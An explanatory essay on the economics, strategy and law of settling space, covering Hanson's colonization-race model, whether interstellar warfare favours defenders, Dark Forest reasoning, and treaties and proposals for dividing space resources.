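In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled how a race to colonize the stars would spread. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", craft that can settle a star system, and each new colony builds up resources and then launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first seed to land gets the system. Colonies have varied values and make their own decisions.

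Each colony has to choose how long to grow before it launches seeds. Suppose its resources start at 1 unit and double every year, each seed takes 1 unit to build, and one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of 10 light years at half the speed of light. A colony that launches after 10 years sends about 1,000 seeds and founds one new colony on average, so its descendants advance 10 light years every 30 years. A colony that waits 20 years sends about a million seeds, enough to found a thousand colonies, but its descendants advance 10 light years only every 40 years. Colonies that launched sooner would already have taken the systems ahead by the time its seeds arrived.

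In Hanson's notation, G is the number of successors a colony can expect: its resources at launch, divided by the resources needed to make a seed and by the number of seeds needed for one to survive. If each generation travels a distance x and takes a time T, the colonies at the frontier are those that maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If G were above 1 there, some colonies could launch a little sooner and become the new frontier. So on average, only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to settle.

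The first settlers might care about art, comfort or their grandchildren. Those who stayed to enjoy their systems would fall behind, so the settlers at the frontier would eventually be those who valued speed most. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile to them, so they would leave huge resources behind. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Slower settlers could use what remained, but if their wave moved at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half as much space.

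This result requires many generations, because selection takes time. *Space races*, a paper on how fast civilisations might settle the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and uses limited resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider sending a one-kilogram probe to each of the 10 billion galaxies within reach. They calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate all the probes to 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute.

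Even if resources in space were abundant, agents would still compete over speed. A spacecraft travelling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy 2.5 million light years away about 23,000 years sooner than one travelling at 99 percent, so a rival that left a thousand years later could still arrive first. The faster launch needs about 3.5 times the energy, but that is still less than a minute of the Sun's output if no energy is wasted.

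The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) poses the problem with two imaginary civilisations. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If probes need as few resources as MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure implies, the Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and keep nearly everything for their citizens. If they had to rebuild an industrial base at every stop and rush on, as in Hanson's model, they could not do both.

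Hanson acknowledged that his model left out property rights and other kinds of coordination between colonies. Hanson (2008) later argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they could agree on who owned which systems before setting out, they would have much less reason to hurry.

### Why settled owners might leave each other alone

Once every star system had an owner, peace would depend on whether attacking was worthwhile. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems would be fairly easy to defend. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued this in detail in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, posted in November 2025, though he warned that he is not a physicist. He imagines two equally advanced civilisations, one using all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Rob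 Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explained the argument in a 2026 video.

The attacker could use lasers, which give no warning because nothing travels faster than light. By Wiblin's figures, the combined output of a galaxy's stars could destroy Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker would have to aim using light that was 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random.

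A heavy projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light could steer towards a moving target. But a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare, and would only need to push the projectile slightly off course. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge, objects that the push would take about 10^20 joules for a projectile of a million tonnes. That is more than "a nudge", but it's only about a millionth of the energy the attacker would have used for the launch.

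An invasion fleet would have to stop when it arrived. If each tonne of ship needed nine tonnes of fuel to brake, the attacker would have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that got there. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), adds that braking ships point their exhaust at the target, and that a large fleet would probably need thousands of years to slow down, in full view of the defenders.

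He concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. Unlike Drexler's case for sharing, this argument holds even if resources don't lose value as an agent gets richer. Wiblin points out that even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another.

The conclusion relies on both sides being equally strong and well prepared. According to the critique, this is circular, and Millidge himself thinks a stronger civilisation would need few resources to destroy a young one that had not yet spread out. Staying safe might also mean giving up some of the most efficient structures, such as solar collectors surrounding a star, because they would be easy targets. An attacker that hated its rival might fight even if it lost more than it gained.

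Defenders also have much less protection when the attacker is close.

| Distance to the target | Time for light to go there and back | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| One light hour (within the solar system) | 2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 6 months |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

Most people in the states or AIs that began a race for space would live on a planet that anyone could attack. An article in Nautilus argues that a war between planets would do every side more harm than good, partly because Earth's strong gravity would speed up any rock thrown at it. Any resulting peace would depend on fear of damage, so an agent that thought it could win with a surprise attack might still try one.

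### Neighbours nobody has seen

Some writers expect conflict between civilisations in space. According to the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, a civilisation should destroy any other it finds before the other can destroy it. Very fast travel could strengthen that motive. Time passes slowly for travellers near the speed of light, and *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) calculates that travellers on a sufficiently fast ship heading for Earth would see humanity go from hunting and gathering to launching space probes in less than a year. Settlers could therefore set out for an empty system and find an armed civilisation there when they arrive.

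Dam (2026) found in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that uncertainty about who else is watching weakens the case for striking first. In one example, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack it in every later period. If nobody else is there, it survives an average of 2.63 periods out of three by striking first and 1.91 by doing nothing. But a hidden third party might help civilisations that hold back and attack those that strike. Striking first is sure to be the better choice only if the chance that a third party acts is at most 44.5 percent. With 200 later periods, that limit falls to 3.9 percent.

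The same reasoning limits the case for trusting a neighbour, since a third party could also punish cooperation. Dam's result is therefore a reason to doubt the Dark Forest argument, but not to expect peace.

Distance may not protect settlers from every danger either. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that some disasters, such as runaway self-replicating machines, could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, and that having many independent settlements makes such a disaster almost inevitable. If each of 1,000 settlements had a one in a million chance of causing one each year, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be about 63 percent. Even settlers with more than enough resources would then have a reason to control one another.

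### What the law settles

If settled star systems are easy to defend, it matters more who gets them first. Suppose a system yields 1 unit a year and its owner values each year's yield at 1 percent less than the last. Secure ownership is worth about 100 units, but a 2 percent yearly risk of losing the system cuts that to about 33. Defences that removed this risk would make later wars less likely, but they would also triple the value of winning the early race. Wiblin expects the division of the universe to depend almost entirely on the brief period of settlement.

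The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. No state may claim the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space, whether by declaring sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. States are responsible for what their companies do there, and may not put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon.

The Outer Space Treaty leaves open who owns ore once a company has dug it up. A 2015 American law gives US citizens the right to own and sell what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles that more than 50 countries have signed, endorse the view that extraction is not in itself a claim to territory. They also provide for "safety zones" around operations, which critics fear could amount to territorial claims in practice. China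 and Russia have not signed the Accords. The treaty also does not limit how much sunlight one country's collectors may take, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international system to share the benefits of mining them. But fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. A United Nations working group is due to recommend principles for the use of space resources by 2027.

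MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on rules for space resources before anyone has a decisive lead. They suggest several options, from an outright ban on owning these resources to a requirement for UN approval before anyone claims or uses them. The rules could be temporary, or take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system could require broad international consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a clause might meet little opposition in a new treaty, since few governments yet care about these missions.

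Dividing space in advance has a modest precedent. Since 1988 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has reserved a satellite position above the equator for every country in certain radio bands, including countries with no satellites. In most other bands, whoever files first has priority. Countries could reserve solar energy in a similar way, and even a small reserve could be generous. If they divided 1 percent of the Sun's output equally among all people, each person would get more than 20 times the energy that all of humanity uses today.

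Enforcement would be hardest beyond the solar system. A government could not recall a probe after launch, and the defences that protect lawful settlers would also protect those who had broken the rules. Inspectors would have to prevent violations before launch, when a violation might involve only a few kilograms of equipment and a few seconds of sunlight.
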